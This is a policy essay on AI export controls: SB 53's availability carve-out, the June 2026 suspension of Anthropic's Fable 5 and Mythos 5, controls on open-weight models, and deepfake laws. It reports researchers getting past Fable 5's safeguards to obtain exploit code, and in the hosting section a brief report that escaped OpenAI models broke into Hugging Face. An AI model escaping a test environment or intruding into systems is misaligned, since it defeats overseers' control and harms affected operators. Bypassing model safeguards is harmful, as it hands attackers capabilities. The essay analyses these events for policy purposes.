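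The clause also covers only information. When a model breaks into a network on its own, its developer can't escape the definition by showing that hacking guides are already public. The phrase "substantially similar form" should also exclude many cases. A biology textbook may contain the facts a beginner needs, but a model that looks at the beginner's failed experiment and explains the mistake provides something quite different.

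Posting a model's answers on an ordinary website opens a loophole that is hard to close. The information then has a source that isn't a model, and the text does not settle whether that source counts. The two kinds of source will be harder to tell apart as AI writes more of the web.

The carve-out probably matters less than it seems to, because a company that relies on it still has all its main duties, including publishing a framework and reporting incidents. These duties are a lighter burden than a ban on selling a model, so there is less reason to want them to lapse.

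Legislators added the carve-out by amendment, according to a bill analysis by the California Legislature. The same amendments removed the Attorney General's power to change by regulation which developers the law covers. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027, so that the law keeps applying to models at the frontier. The law now covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties apply to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue.

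This yearly review could produce another kind of lapse. If the legislature raises the threshold as the frontier advances, the law will stop covering a model because better models exist, even though the model is just as dangerous as before. Legislators wanted to spare smaller companies behind the frontier, but they also wrote that these companies' models might one day pose a catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

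### Clauses in developers' own frameworks

Companies have written looser clauses into their own policies. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed it to adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic's 2025 policy similarly allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protections, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. In that case, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the total risk and press the American government to regulate.

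OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival is the most useful of these conditions, because it stops two companies from taking turns lowering their safeguards until none are left. But under both clauses, the company decided for itself whether a rival's model was comparable, when relaxing its own rules would save it money.

SB 53 makes this somewhat harder to do quietly. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification for the change within 30 days. A company that used a clause already in its framework could argue that it hadn't changed anything, but it would still have to summarize its risk assessments when it released its next model. The law also forbids materially false statements about whether a company is following its framework.

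### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Amazon researchers then found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws for them and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

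After the government learned of Amazon's report, the Commerce Department issued a directive barring every foreign national from both models, which Anthropic received at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. Its other models stayed online.

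Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, call the June order the first American export control applied to an AI model rather than to chips. The Diffusion Rule covered model weights on paper, but BIS never enforced it. The June order was also broader because it cut off the service itself, while the Diffusion Rule controlled copies of the weights and expressly left customers free to use a model over the internet. The Diffusion Rule also exempted the permanent employees of American and allied companies.

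Anthropic objected the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It wrote that the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. It had reviewed a report that it believed had led to the order, and said the capability shown there was "widely available from other models (including OpenAI's GPT-5.5)". It described the flaws it had seen in a demonstration as minor and already known, and said other public models could find them too.

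The government feared that hostile actors would get past Fable 5's safeguards, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with more safeguards, so someone who removed enough of them would have one of the best hacking tools in existence. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* mentions reports, based on anonymous sources, that officials were worried about a particular group linked to China.

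On 13 June Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download, and advertised that customers could use it in any country. Graylin and Rosenwasser read this release, and the open or alternative models that the city government of Rio de Janeiro and a Japanese company announced soon afterwards, as deliberate responses. Z.ai can't have trained the model overnight, so at most it chose the date and the sales pitch in response. The release still gave foreign customers a reason to question depending on an American service that Washington could switch off in an evening.

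On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said exports would no longer need a licence. In return, The Next Web reports, Anthropic promised to search for and deal with security weaknesses itself, tell officials about malicious use, and contribute to standards for later models.

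According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company and the government together trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, so that officials could test both before release. It promised to tell the government about serious ways around its safeguards and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research.

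The new filter inconveniences honest users because it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which is one of the models that, by Anthropic's account, could do everything Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do. If that is right, the filter by itself withholds little from anyone, and the case for it is that it keeps users further away from the much more dangerous things Fable 5 can do.

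### Was the capability available elsewhere?

Anthropic added on 30 June that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an earlier model from Moonshot, could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tested could write the code demonstrating the single exploit. Five of the eight were Anthropic's own, including Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model.

Anthropic ran these tests itself. It says CAISI tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the change and agreed that they were very strong, but that finding doesn't show whether other models could do the same things. Anthropic also reviewed the evidence with the government and with Amazon, though its post does not name an outside body that repeated the comparison. A good independent test would give each model the same material without hints, since a tester who knows where a flaw is can easily steer a weaker model towards it.

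Anthropic had a lot to gain if its claim was believed. Bove reports that investors had valued it at $965 billion in May and that it had recently filed to sell shares to the public. Two of its newest products were offline, and its customers could switch to competitors. The claim may still be true, and Anthropic named models that other people could test. But a regulator shouldn't end a control on such evidence alone.

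Even if Anthropic's tests were accurate, they did not fully answer the government's concern. Anthropic compared what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report with what other models could do, but officials were worried about what Fable 5 might do if someone got further past its safeguards. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model, and has said that somebody will probably find a general way round the safeguards eventually. A small breach is some evidence that a larger one is possible, even if the small one's results are easy to get elsewhere.

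GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on AISI's short hacking tasks, and Opus 4.6 was among the models that reproduced the demonstration, so GLM-5.2 could probably have reproduced it too. But GLM-5.2 did far worse than the leading American models on the later browser attacks, so it was no substitute for Mythos 5. The argument from diffusion therefore worked against an order meant to stop the kind of output in Amazon's report, but not against one meant to protect the full abilities of the underlying model.

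It also matters whether the government can restrict the substitute. GPT-5.5 is a closed American model, so officials could have issued the same order to OpenAI. Restricting only Anthropic was unfair to the company, but the government could have fixed that by restricting both. Graylin and Rosenwasser say that the administration later extended restrictions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Kimi K2.7 was the only foreign model on Anthropic's list, so it was the only one to which BIS's older test of foreign availability would have applied.

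The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which BIS now makes its export rules, also deals with availability. When officials control an emerging technology, they have to consider its development in foreign countries, the control's effect on American research, and how well the control would limit the technology's spread. Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, thinks most controls on AI software would do little good by these standards. But officials only have to weigh these factors, so a control doesn't lapse when one of them counts against it. Cremean also argues that courts will uphold the agencies' export decisions, so a company that thinks officials have misjudged availability can't expect much help from a judge.

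Lifting the order did not settle the matter either. Lutnick's statement, quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, cited alignment across the government and American leadership in AI, not what other models could do. Officials may have accepted Anthropic's evidence or been satisfied with the new filter and the promises. The Next Web reports that several news outlets also pointed to industry criticism and the fear that foreign rivals would gain ground.

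After the episode, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for the severity of such breaches. One of its four criteria is how far a breach takes the user "beyond existing tools", and the score is low if weaker AI models can already do the same. The other criteria are how many kinds of attack the technique opens up, how much work it takes to turn the result into a real attack, and how easily other people could discover the technique. The scale is better than a clause that considers only availability, because a breach that adds little today can still score highly for breadth. But the companies writing the scale will also have to respond to high scores.

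### Who sets the standard

The main objection to availability clauses is that they let the least careful developer decide when a rule stops applying. Suppose five companies each have a dangerous model, and a rule restricts any model stronger than the best published one. If one company publishes its model, the rule stops applying to the other four. They can then relax their precautions, and the next careless release starts from a lower standard. The Diffusion Rule would have worked almost exactly like this, since publication never needed a licence and each publication could raise the limit for everyone else. A foreign government that disliked the limit could have raised it by paying for a release.

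Defenders of the clauses reply that once an equally capable model is on public servers, a law without such clauses still restricts the four cautious companies that comply, but does not keep the capability from anyone willing to download it. Those companies' customers go to the fifth company's model, where nobody watches for misuse. Graylin and Rosenwasser give figures that fit this pattern. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Most of that growth can't be a reaction to the June order, though, and price may explain much of it. The growth shows how readily ordinary customers switch models, but not whether attackers do.

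Which side is right depends largely on who the careless developer is. If it is an American company that has not yet published its weights, the legislature can make it follow the same rule, so relaxing the rule for everyone else would be strange. If the weights are already public, or the company is abroad, the government can't do this. A well-designed clause would therefore count only substitutes that the government can't realistically restrict. California goes further and refuses to count any other model. That is reasonable for a duty to assess and report risks, which remains useful whatever rivals do, but it would be hard to defend for a ban on sales.

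The objection is also weaker if only part of the control lapses. A company could stop limiting a model to vetted customers but still watch for abuse, close attackers' accounts and report incidents. These duties don't depend on the capability being scarce, and they keep the company's service safer than the public download. A clause that removes only the limit on access gives a careless developer much less influence over everyone else.

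### What a trigger has to specify

The rules described so far use very different tests:

| Rule | Capability compared | What counts as a substitute | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule, 2025 | General ability, converted into training operations | Any published model | The company, or BIS if asked |
| California's SB 53 | Information the model gives out | A public source that isn't a foundation model | The developer at first, in its own risk assessment |
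| OpenAI's framework, 2025 | High-risk capabilities | A rival's system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI |

The capability has to be specific enough to test. An order about hacking could lapse based on results from the browser tests that AISI and CAISI ran. The rule might treat another model as a substitute once it gained full control of the target on at least 15 of the 41 flaws. The leading models averaged 20. Kimi K3 scored well on general tests but would not have met this threshold, so the order would have stayed in force. The government would also have to say at the start whether it was restricting the model's ordinary output or what an attacker could get by defeating its safeguards. In June, it would then have been clear which of Anthropic's comparisons mattered.

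The trigger must also specify whom the control is meant to stop, because a substitute for one group may be useless to another. A foreign intelligence service can run a very large downloaded model on its own servers, but someone acting on impulse needs a cheap website that will run it for them without asking questions. If a control is meant to stop both, the government can relax it in steps. Once hostile states have an equivalent, the government has little reason to keep the original from hospitals and security firms, even if it stays off general sale. The government did something like this on 26 June when it restored access to Mythos 5 for selected organizations, though it cited progress in its talks with Anthropic, not the availability of substitutes.

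Neither the developer nor the office that imposed the control should have the last word on whether a substitute exists. The developer wants to sell its model, and officials who issued an order are reluctant to find that it was pointless. CAISI has the skills to run the tests, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which issued the June order. Publishing the tasks, conditions and scores would let other laboratories check its findings. Tasks that would help attackers would have to stay secret, but a foreign body such as AISI could repeat them. The terms of the rule itself should also be public. According to Tech Brew, the White House doesn't plan to publish the text of its voluntary review framework, so outsiders can't tell whether the apparent omission of open-weight models is related to availability.

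The government also has to decide quickly. The old procedure for foreign availability can take five months, about as long as open models take to catch up on hacking. A control could become obsolete, and the next generation of models could arrive, before the government ruled on the first claim. Faster decisions are possible, since AISI and CAISI published preliminary results on Kimi K3 the same month Moonshot released it.

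A yearly review like California's is too slow for a restriction on access. If an adequate substitute is equally likely to appear at any time of the year, the restriction will outlast its justification by six months on average, compared with six weeks if reviews happen every three months. Officials can also prepare before a substitute appears. NTIA recommended in 2024 that the government watch "leading indicators", including what the best closed models can do, because open models tend to follow within months. When a second closed developer reaches the restricted capability, officials should start testing the open models.

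At each review, the control should end unless the government renews it and publishes its reasons. Officials may sometimes have good reason to renew it even though a substitute exists, for instance if they are close to an agreement to remove the substitute from the main hosting services, or if defenders need a few more weeks to repair a flaw. The 1979 export law gave the President up to 18 months to negotiate with foreign suppliers. For AI, a single three-month extension would be closer to the time open models take to catch up, and the government should have to state in advance what it expects to achieve by then.

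## Where a published AI model can still be controlled

In June 2026 the American government took two closed models offline by sending their owner a letter. It could not have done this to a published model, because no company can switch one off. That problem arose a month later with Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July, promising to publish its weights on 27 July. Before the weights were due, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions were "on the table", along with placing Chinese developers on the Entity List. There were also reports that officials might forbid American companies to use Chinese open models. By September, according to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026), the administration was also considering an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting these models.

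Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work on published models, but "only at the right chokepoints". Controls are possible at several points between a model's training and its use. Rules about chips, copying, training data and testing apply before publication, so they affect only unpublished models. Rules about download sites, hosting companies and business users can affect a published model, but only through the people who use those services.

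### Chips and rented computers

Training a large model takes far more computing than running one. If a chip performs 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law, would need about 25,000 chips for three months. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for running Kimi K3, which would cost about $190 an hour at $3 an hour per chip. A criminal gang could afford that. Restricting chips therefore limits who can train new models much more than it limits who can run published ones.

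Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, considers chip controls the most direct way to stop authoritarian governments from building stronger models than the United States has. He thinks China makes too few chips to do this without American ones. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls the idea of a permanent chokepoint mistaken, because developers learn to do more with fewer chips, enforcement has gaps, and the grey market is growing faster than the agencies that police it. Chinese companies are also adapting their models to domestic hardware. Sharma reports that eight Chinese chipmakers had DeepSeek's spring 2026 model running on their chips the day it came out, though running a model on a chip is much easier than training one on it.

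Graylin and Rosenwasser call the belief that denial keeps the United States ahead a fallacy. The lag between Chinese and American models has shrunk while the controls have been in force, but it might have shrunk faster without them. An article in Just Security puts the lag at about seven months on average since 2023 and attributes it partly to the American lead in computing power. This evidence is consistent with the controls delaying each generation of Chinese models by a few months. It doesn't establish whether that delay justifies the burden on American chipmakers and on foreign universities and companies that want the chips for ordinary work.

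A developer that can't buy chips may rent them. On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule on Chinese companies' remote access to computing power, which the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes in *Unpacking the Remote Access Rule*. Developers can try to get round such rules by renting through a company registered elsewhere or dividing the work among several providers. An order for 25,000 chips is still hard to hide, but an order for 64 chips for an afternoon looks like any other customer's. Requiring identity checks only for very large orders would leave most lawful customers alone, but it would also miss nearly everyone who only wants to run a published model.

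### Copying from closed models

Distilling a rival's model needs much less computing than training one from scratch, so it weakens the chip controls. Amodei thinks it can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the best American ones, but no closer. But Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, quotes Dean Ball of OpenAI, who didn't think distillation could explain away Kimi K3's performance, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who thinks it is becoming less important. Ball's judgment is somewhat more credible because his employer would benefit from the opposite conclusion.

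A company can restrict distillation without any new law. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) summarizes the measures Anthropic described in October. Users can no longer edit a conversation's history to extract the model's reasoning, and older models can't read the reasoning of newer ones. Anthropic also uses software to find customers who seem to be collecting answers in bulk, then cuts their quotas, closes their accounts, or charges them for requests that return nothing useful. It said the measures had reduced the amount of reasoning text that could be extracted by 90% to 99%.

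Developers can evade access controls by hiding who they are. DeepSeek employees reached American models through disguised third-party services, according to a disclosure cited in the same Just Security article. Developers can also move to a provider with weaker defences, which is why Anthropic asked its competitors to adopt defences similar to its own.

Anthropic acknowledges that its measures reduce its revenue and may disrupt legitimate users. It says its detection system's false alarm rate is below 0.1%. If that figure applies to accounts, a provider with two million customers could still wrongly flag up to 2,000 of them. A wrongly flagged business can lose a service that its own products depend on, so it needs a quick way to appeal.

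The industry letter that Nvidia published in July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), defends distillation as a common technique but accepts that unlawful extraction needs "targeted legal and commercial frameworks". Amodei says he wants such frameworks too. A law against using false identities to collect answers from a rival's model would punish deception, so it would still have a purpose after models spread. But it would protect less over time, because anyone can distill from a published model without a provider watching.

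### What the developer leaves out of training

Users who have a model's weights can undo its training to refuse dangerous requests, and Uren cites research from May 2026 showing that they can do it quickly. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data might work for longer, because removing the refusals doesn't give the model knowledge it never had.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological weapons from the training data of small models, then tried to teach the models the missing material. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this further training and did about as well as unfiltered models on unrelated tasks. But they could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it along with the question.

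Moonshot tried something similar with a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October 2026. The company removed cyberattack material from the training data, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The model's predecessor had scored 33%.

The model failed 19% of the test, twice the 9.5% it would have failed without the removal. But it still gained 48 points over its predecessor, compared with the 57.5 it would have gained otherwise, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. The loss could be larger on harder work, since a test on which a model scores 90% has little room left to show further gains. Even so, the release made a far better hacking tool available to anyone with the hardware to run it.

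Dangerous abilities are probably easier to remove from a model in biology than in hacking. Someone working with a dangerous virus needs particular facts, which a developer can find and delete. Hacking depends much more on understanding how programs work, which a model also needs in order to write and repair them. Removing everything useful to a hacker would leave little to teach the model about programming. One test of one model isn't enough to prove this explanation, but the explanation is consistent with Z.ai's surprise at how fast GLM-5.3's hacking ability grew.

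Filtering the training data is worth doing because its effect carries over to every copy of the model, including copies whose refusals have been removed. It will delay an opportunistic misuser more than a skilled attacker, who can supply the missing material or train the model on it. It also makes the model somewhat less useful to defenders, who need many of the same skills and can't apply for an exception as they could with a hosted service.

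A government that required filtering would have trouble checking compliance, since developers rarely publish their training data. It could test the finished model for the knowledge that filtering should have removed, but a poor score might only mean that the tester hadn't tried hard enough. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues list sixteen unsolved problems in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, covering training data, training methods, testing, deployment and tracking modified copies. Amodei points to another approach, modular training, in which the developer tries to confine dangerous knowledge to a part of the model that the developer can leave out of the release.

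### Testing before release

Publication can't be reversed, so the last chance to stop a dangerous model is just before it is published. Few developers can build such a model, so they are easy to find. Amodei wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks on every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with weaker models from start-ups and universities exempt. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) similarly recommends matching how open a model is to its assessed risk, which gives developers options between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

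The EU's AI Act already regulates some published models. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) notes that the Act exempts developers of open-source general-purpose models from some of its duties. The exemption doesn't cover models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk. Developers must evaluate the safety of those models whether or not the weights are public.

A developer can avoid a testing rule by publishing from a country that doesn't have one. Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global to be effective and that China would have to agree. He thinks agreement is possible on biological weapons, which threaten China too. Until China agrees, an American rule would delay American open models, which already trail Chinese ones, and leave Moonshot and Z.ai free to publish.

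The Chinese government can stop Chinese developers from publishing their models' weights. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, President Xi Jinping called for openness and sharing in AI, but also for "security and controllability". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that Beijing hasn't decided how to balance the two. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, expects China's most powerful models to stop being freely downloadable. Beijing has since announced draft export controls, which CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* treats as a possible turn away from Beijing's long support for openness. In early November, Moonshot was still able to publish Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights.

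If Beijing did cut off new open-weight releases, people would keep the models they had already downloaded, but those models would gradually fall behind. Sharma thinks China's leverage comes from this, since a country that has built its public services on Chinese models depends on getting the next one. A cutoff would seriously harm lawful users in poorer countries, many of which chose open weights to avoid depending on a foreign supplier. It would also weaken the claim that restrictions on American models are pointless because an equivalent will soon be free.

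### Download sites and free speech

Downloading Kimi K3's weights over a 100-megabit connection takes at least 31 hours. Most people would start with Hugging Face, and an American order could make it remove them. Anyone who still wanted the weights could try a Chinese site or a file-sharing network, or get a copy on a disk from a friend. The order would stop people who give up when the first link fails, along with many students and small companies who would have done nothing wrong.

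A milder rule would let sites keep the files but require them to check who downloads them. A second article in Just Security argues that such checks would destroy open access and do little about misuse inside the United States.

A narrower rule could require sites to restrict altered copies of a model if their uploaders advertise that they have removed the safeguards. This would make stripped copies harder for opportunists to find than the official model. Researchers who study stripped models could apply for access, and everyone else could still download the original. But uploaders would soon stop advertising the removal, and a site with millions of files can't test them all.

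In the United States, requiring permission to publish weights also raises a free-speech question. The Bernstein panel treated source code as a way for programmers to exchange ideas, but weights are billions of numbers that nobody reads. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued in Lawfare in 2024 that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute them. But people also publish weights as part of scientific work, and other researchers learn from studying them, much as they learn from code.

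Courts haven't settled whether model weights are speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections anyway. When American courts have allowed officials to review speech in advance, they have usually required clear standards, a short deadline and prompt access to a judge. The encryption licences of the 1990s lacked all of these. Including them in a licensing system for weights would burden the government little if its reasons were good, and would help a developer whose model officials had misjudged, even if weights turned out not to be speech.

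A ban on downloading would also have to meet the standard from the Junger case, which would be hard while the same file was available abroad. Sharma thinks such a ban may be unlawful. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask whether anyone could implement one and what it would mean for countries that want control over their own technology. Duties on companies that sell access to a model raise fewer of these problems, because they regulate a commercial service rather than the file.

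### Hosting companies

A company that hosts a published model can check customers, filter requests, notice an attack in progress and close the account, all of which the developer gave up by publishing. Stout, who wants the US government to abandon export controls on models, also sees a role for the firms that provide access. Chatham House suggests controlling access through hosting companies as one of several layers of safeguards.

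Hosts are a practical place to apply a rule, and Moonshot already does so. Kimi K3 is free to download, but its licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement. If a company in Beijing can expect large hosts to negotiate with it, a government can expect them to meet a safety standard.

The limits are much like those of DNA screening. A persistent attacker needs only one host that makes no checks, and can also rent bare machines and install the model on them, where the rental company can see little beyond billing information. Small models don't need a host. The rule works best for large models and unskilled users, who would otherwise benefit most from a new release.

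R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only determines "who can use it easily". Limiting easy use is often worthwhile for a host, because opportunistic misusers won't look for a harder way.

Lawful customers would pay more and lose some privacy, since a host that watches for abuse has to read at least some of what they send. Hosts would also refuse some legitimate requests by mistake, as happened to Hugging Face while it was investigating its July break-in. Uren explains that the intruders were OpenAI models that had escaped a test. A rule for hosts would need a fast way to approve security teams, and it should leave companies free to run a model on their own machines.

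The reported plan to make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models would regulate models by where they come from, not by what customers do with them. If American hosts dropped Kimi K3, many customers would switch to another model, but some would buy access directly from Moonshot, a Chinese company. Moonshot would then receive their data, and no American host would be watching for abuse. Requiring hosts to monitor every powerful model, whatever its origin, would avoid this.

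### Government buyers and other businesses

Sharma reports that every restriction the US Congress has enacted on Chinese models works through the government's own purchases. A defence law of December 2025 required DeepSeek's models to be removed from Pentagon systems within 30 days. Two pending proposals go further. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October 2026, would bar federal agencies from using AI models from "foreign entities of concern" or buying software built on them, with some exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would cover models from ten named Chinese companies and models substantially derived from them.

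The rules cover derived models to stop suppliers from slightly altering a Chinese model and renaming it. This part will be hard to apply because developers mix and retrain published models all the time, and a small software company may not know the whole history of the one it uses. Zhou expects the rules to make contractors more cautious than the law requires, so that some avoid Chinese models even in products they don't sell to the government.

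These purchasing rules don't depend on keeping a model scarce. A government may reasonably refuse to put software it distrusts on its own computers even if everyone else has it. That justification covers only the government's systems, not a bakery that uses Kimi K3 to answer email. Amodei made the same point about a general ban on business use, arguing that it would do nothing about attacks because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

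The law firm Cooley advises businesses to weigh running a model themselves against paying a host, which may offer contractual protection and established security controls but raises questions about data privacy. A company that chooses a host becomes subject to a supplier's safeguards again, though no law requires that choice.

### Whether controls on the chain amount to a ban

Nvidia's letter was the industry's answer to the reported American plans. It began with 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face, and more than 200 others signed later. Masnick (2026), of the technology site Techdirt, reports that OpenAI and Google were not among the first signatories but signed within days. Anthropic, which has never published a model's weights, had still not signed. Both sides had a commercial interest, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells the chips on which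 people run open ones.

The letter accepts that developers can't control weights once they are published and that altered copies are hard to trace, but it still opposes prohibition. It argues that defenders need models as good as the attackers', that many independent researchers will find flaws one company would miss, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. It asks for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms".

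Amodei replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He asked for chip controls, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory testing. He disputed the claim that wide access necessarily favors defenders, especially in biology, where an attacker might make a virus quickly but a vaccine campaign takes years. His objection to waiting for demonstrated harm is sound for biology, because nobody could withdraw the model by the time the harm had been demonstrated.

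Critics thought the three measures were little different from a ban. Masnick charges in his headline that Anthropic "just wants to ban everything that makes them good". Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, was among those who warned of regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the largest companies from competition. The law firm Mishcon de Reya found it odd that an industry sued for training on allegedly pirated books would complain about distillation. It also objected that keeping AI from China is a policy about which countries should be powerful and "not a safety argument".

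Mishcon de Reya is right about the chip controls, and Amodei largely agrees. His main reason for supporting the controls is the military balance between states, and he considers it irrelevant whether a Chinese model's weights are public. The spread of open models therefore has little effect on that reason. Someone who rejects that reason can still support testing, which has a separate justification.

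The charge of a hidden ban on open models is strongest against testing, and whether it is fair depends on how the test treats safeguards. Suppose a model is judged unsafe to release without safeguards if it can take full control of the target on at least 15 of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench. An open model that managed 16 would have to stay private because anyone could remove its safeguards, while a closed model that managed 20 might still go on sale behind its filters. The test would therefore limit the capability of open models but not closed ones. Amodei could answer that the risks differ, since a company can still monitor a closed model and withdraw it. His critics could answer that such a limit will eventually shut out every open model that competes with the best closed ones.

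MacCarthy calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but opposes exempting them from duties to reduce risk. This position is easier to defend if the limit applies to one measured danger and officials revisit it whenever someone publishes an equally capable model. Kimi K3, the model that started the dispute, would have passed this hacking test because it never took full control of a target.

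## Laws against harmful uses of AI tools anyone can run

Few people own the 64 specialised chips that Kimi K3 runs on, so a government that wants to control it can regulate the companies that host it. Image generation is much harder to control. Stable Diffusion, which makes images from written descriptions, has been free to download since 2022 and runs on an ordinary laptop. Users can add small files that make it better at depicting a particular subject, such as one person's face. Phone apps and websites offer a simpler service, usually called "nudification", which turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fake intimate image. Making sexual images of real people is therefore probably the harmful AI capability that has spread furthest. It costs almost nothing, takes little skill, and can be done at home without going through any company that could stop it.

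Lawmakers in the United States and Britain have mostly left general image models alone. They punish people who publish harmful images and put duties on the websites that carry them, and Britain has also banned tools built to make them. The penalties for publishing work like counterfeiting law, which applies no matter what equipment the counterfeiter used.

### Publishing a fake intimate image

The main American law is the U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), its criminal part applied at once, while platforms had a year to prepare for the rest. The Act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online without consent. It also covers a "digital forgery", meaning a software-made intimate image that a reasonable person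 couldn't tell from a genuine one. The definition depends on the result, so the Act treats a publisher the same whether they used a downloaded model, a paid app or an ordinary photo editor.

For a forgery that shows an adult, prosecutors must prove that the person did not consent to its publication and had not already exposed, publicly or commercially, what the image shows. The image must not be a matter of public concern, and the publisher must have intended or caused harm, which can be psychological or reputational. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. If the image shows a minor, the maximum is three years, and prosecutors must instead prove that the publisher intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child or to satisfy someone's sexual desire. Older laws with much heavier penalties still apply when an image counts as child pornography.

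The offence of publishing a realistic fake of someone still serves its purpose once anyone can make one, because publication wrongs the person shown. But police have to find the publisher, who is often anonymous. The offence also doesn't cover unpublished fakes or fakes that nobody would take for real, though even a crude fake can humiliate a teenager.

English law goes further. Since 6 February 2026, the date set by the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026*, it has been an offence to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask somebody else to create one. The ban on asking covers people who find a stranger online to make the image instead of learning to use the software themselves.

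British prosecutors could already use existing law against people who made abuse images of children with AI. In October 2024 a court in Bolton sentenced Hugh Nelson to 18 years in prison for offences that included using AI software to turn ordinary photographs of real children into abuse images. Part of the sentence was for encouraging other people to abuse children.

### The 48-hour removal duty

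Convicting the publisher doesn't take the image offline, so the American Act also requires "covered platforms" to remove it on request. The law firm Nelson Mullins (2025) describes these as websites and apps that serve the public and mainly provide a forum for user content. The person in the image, or their representative, must send a signed request that identifies the image and its location, states a good-faith belief that there was no consent, and gives contact details. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and any copies it can identify with reasonable efforts, as the law firm ZwillGen explains. A platform that fails can face a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026).

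The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, enforces this part of the Take It Down Act. ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* (2026) reports that the agency sent reminders to large companies such as Meta, TikTok and X, began enforcement on 19 May 2026, and sent warning letters a day later. The FTC (2026) also opened a website where victims can complain about platforms that ignore a valid request or have no way to make one.

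The FTC warned 12 companies that sell nudification tools that they appeared to be breaking the law because they gave victims no way to request the removal of images on their platforms. It did not accuse them of breaking the law by making the images, since the Act doesn't ban the tool. A company that sends images privately to its customers may publish nothing, and could argue that it isn't a forum for users' content. The FTC also said that the letters were not a formal finding of violation. A company could perhaps satisfy the agency by adding a request form and keep selling the same service.

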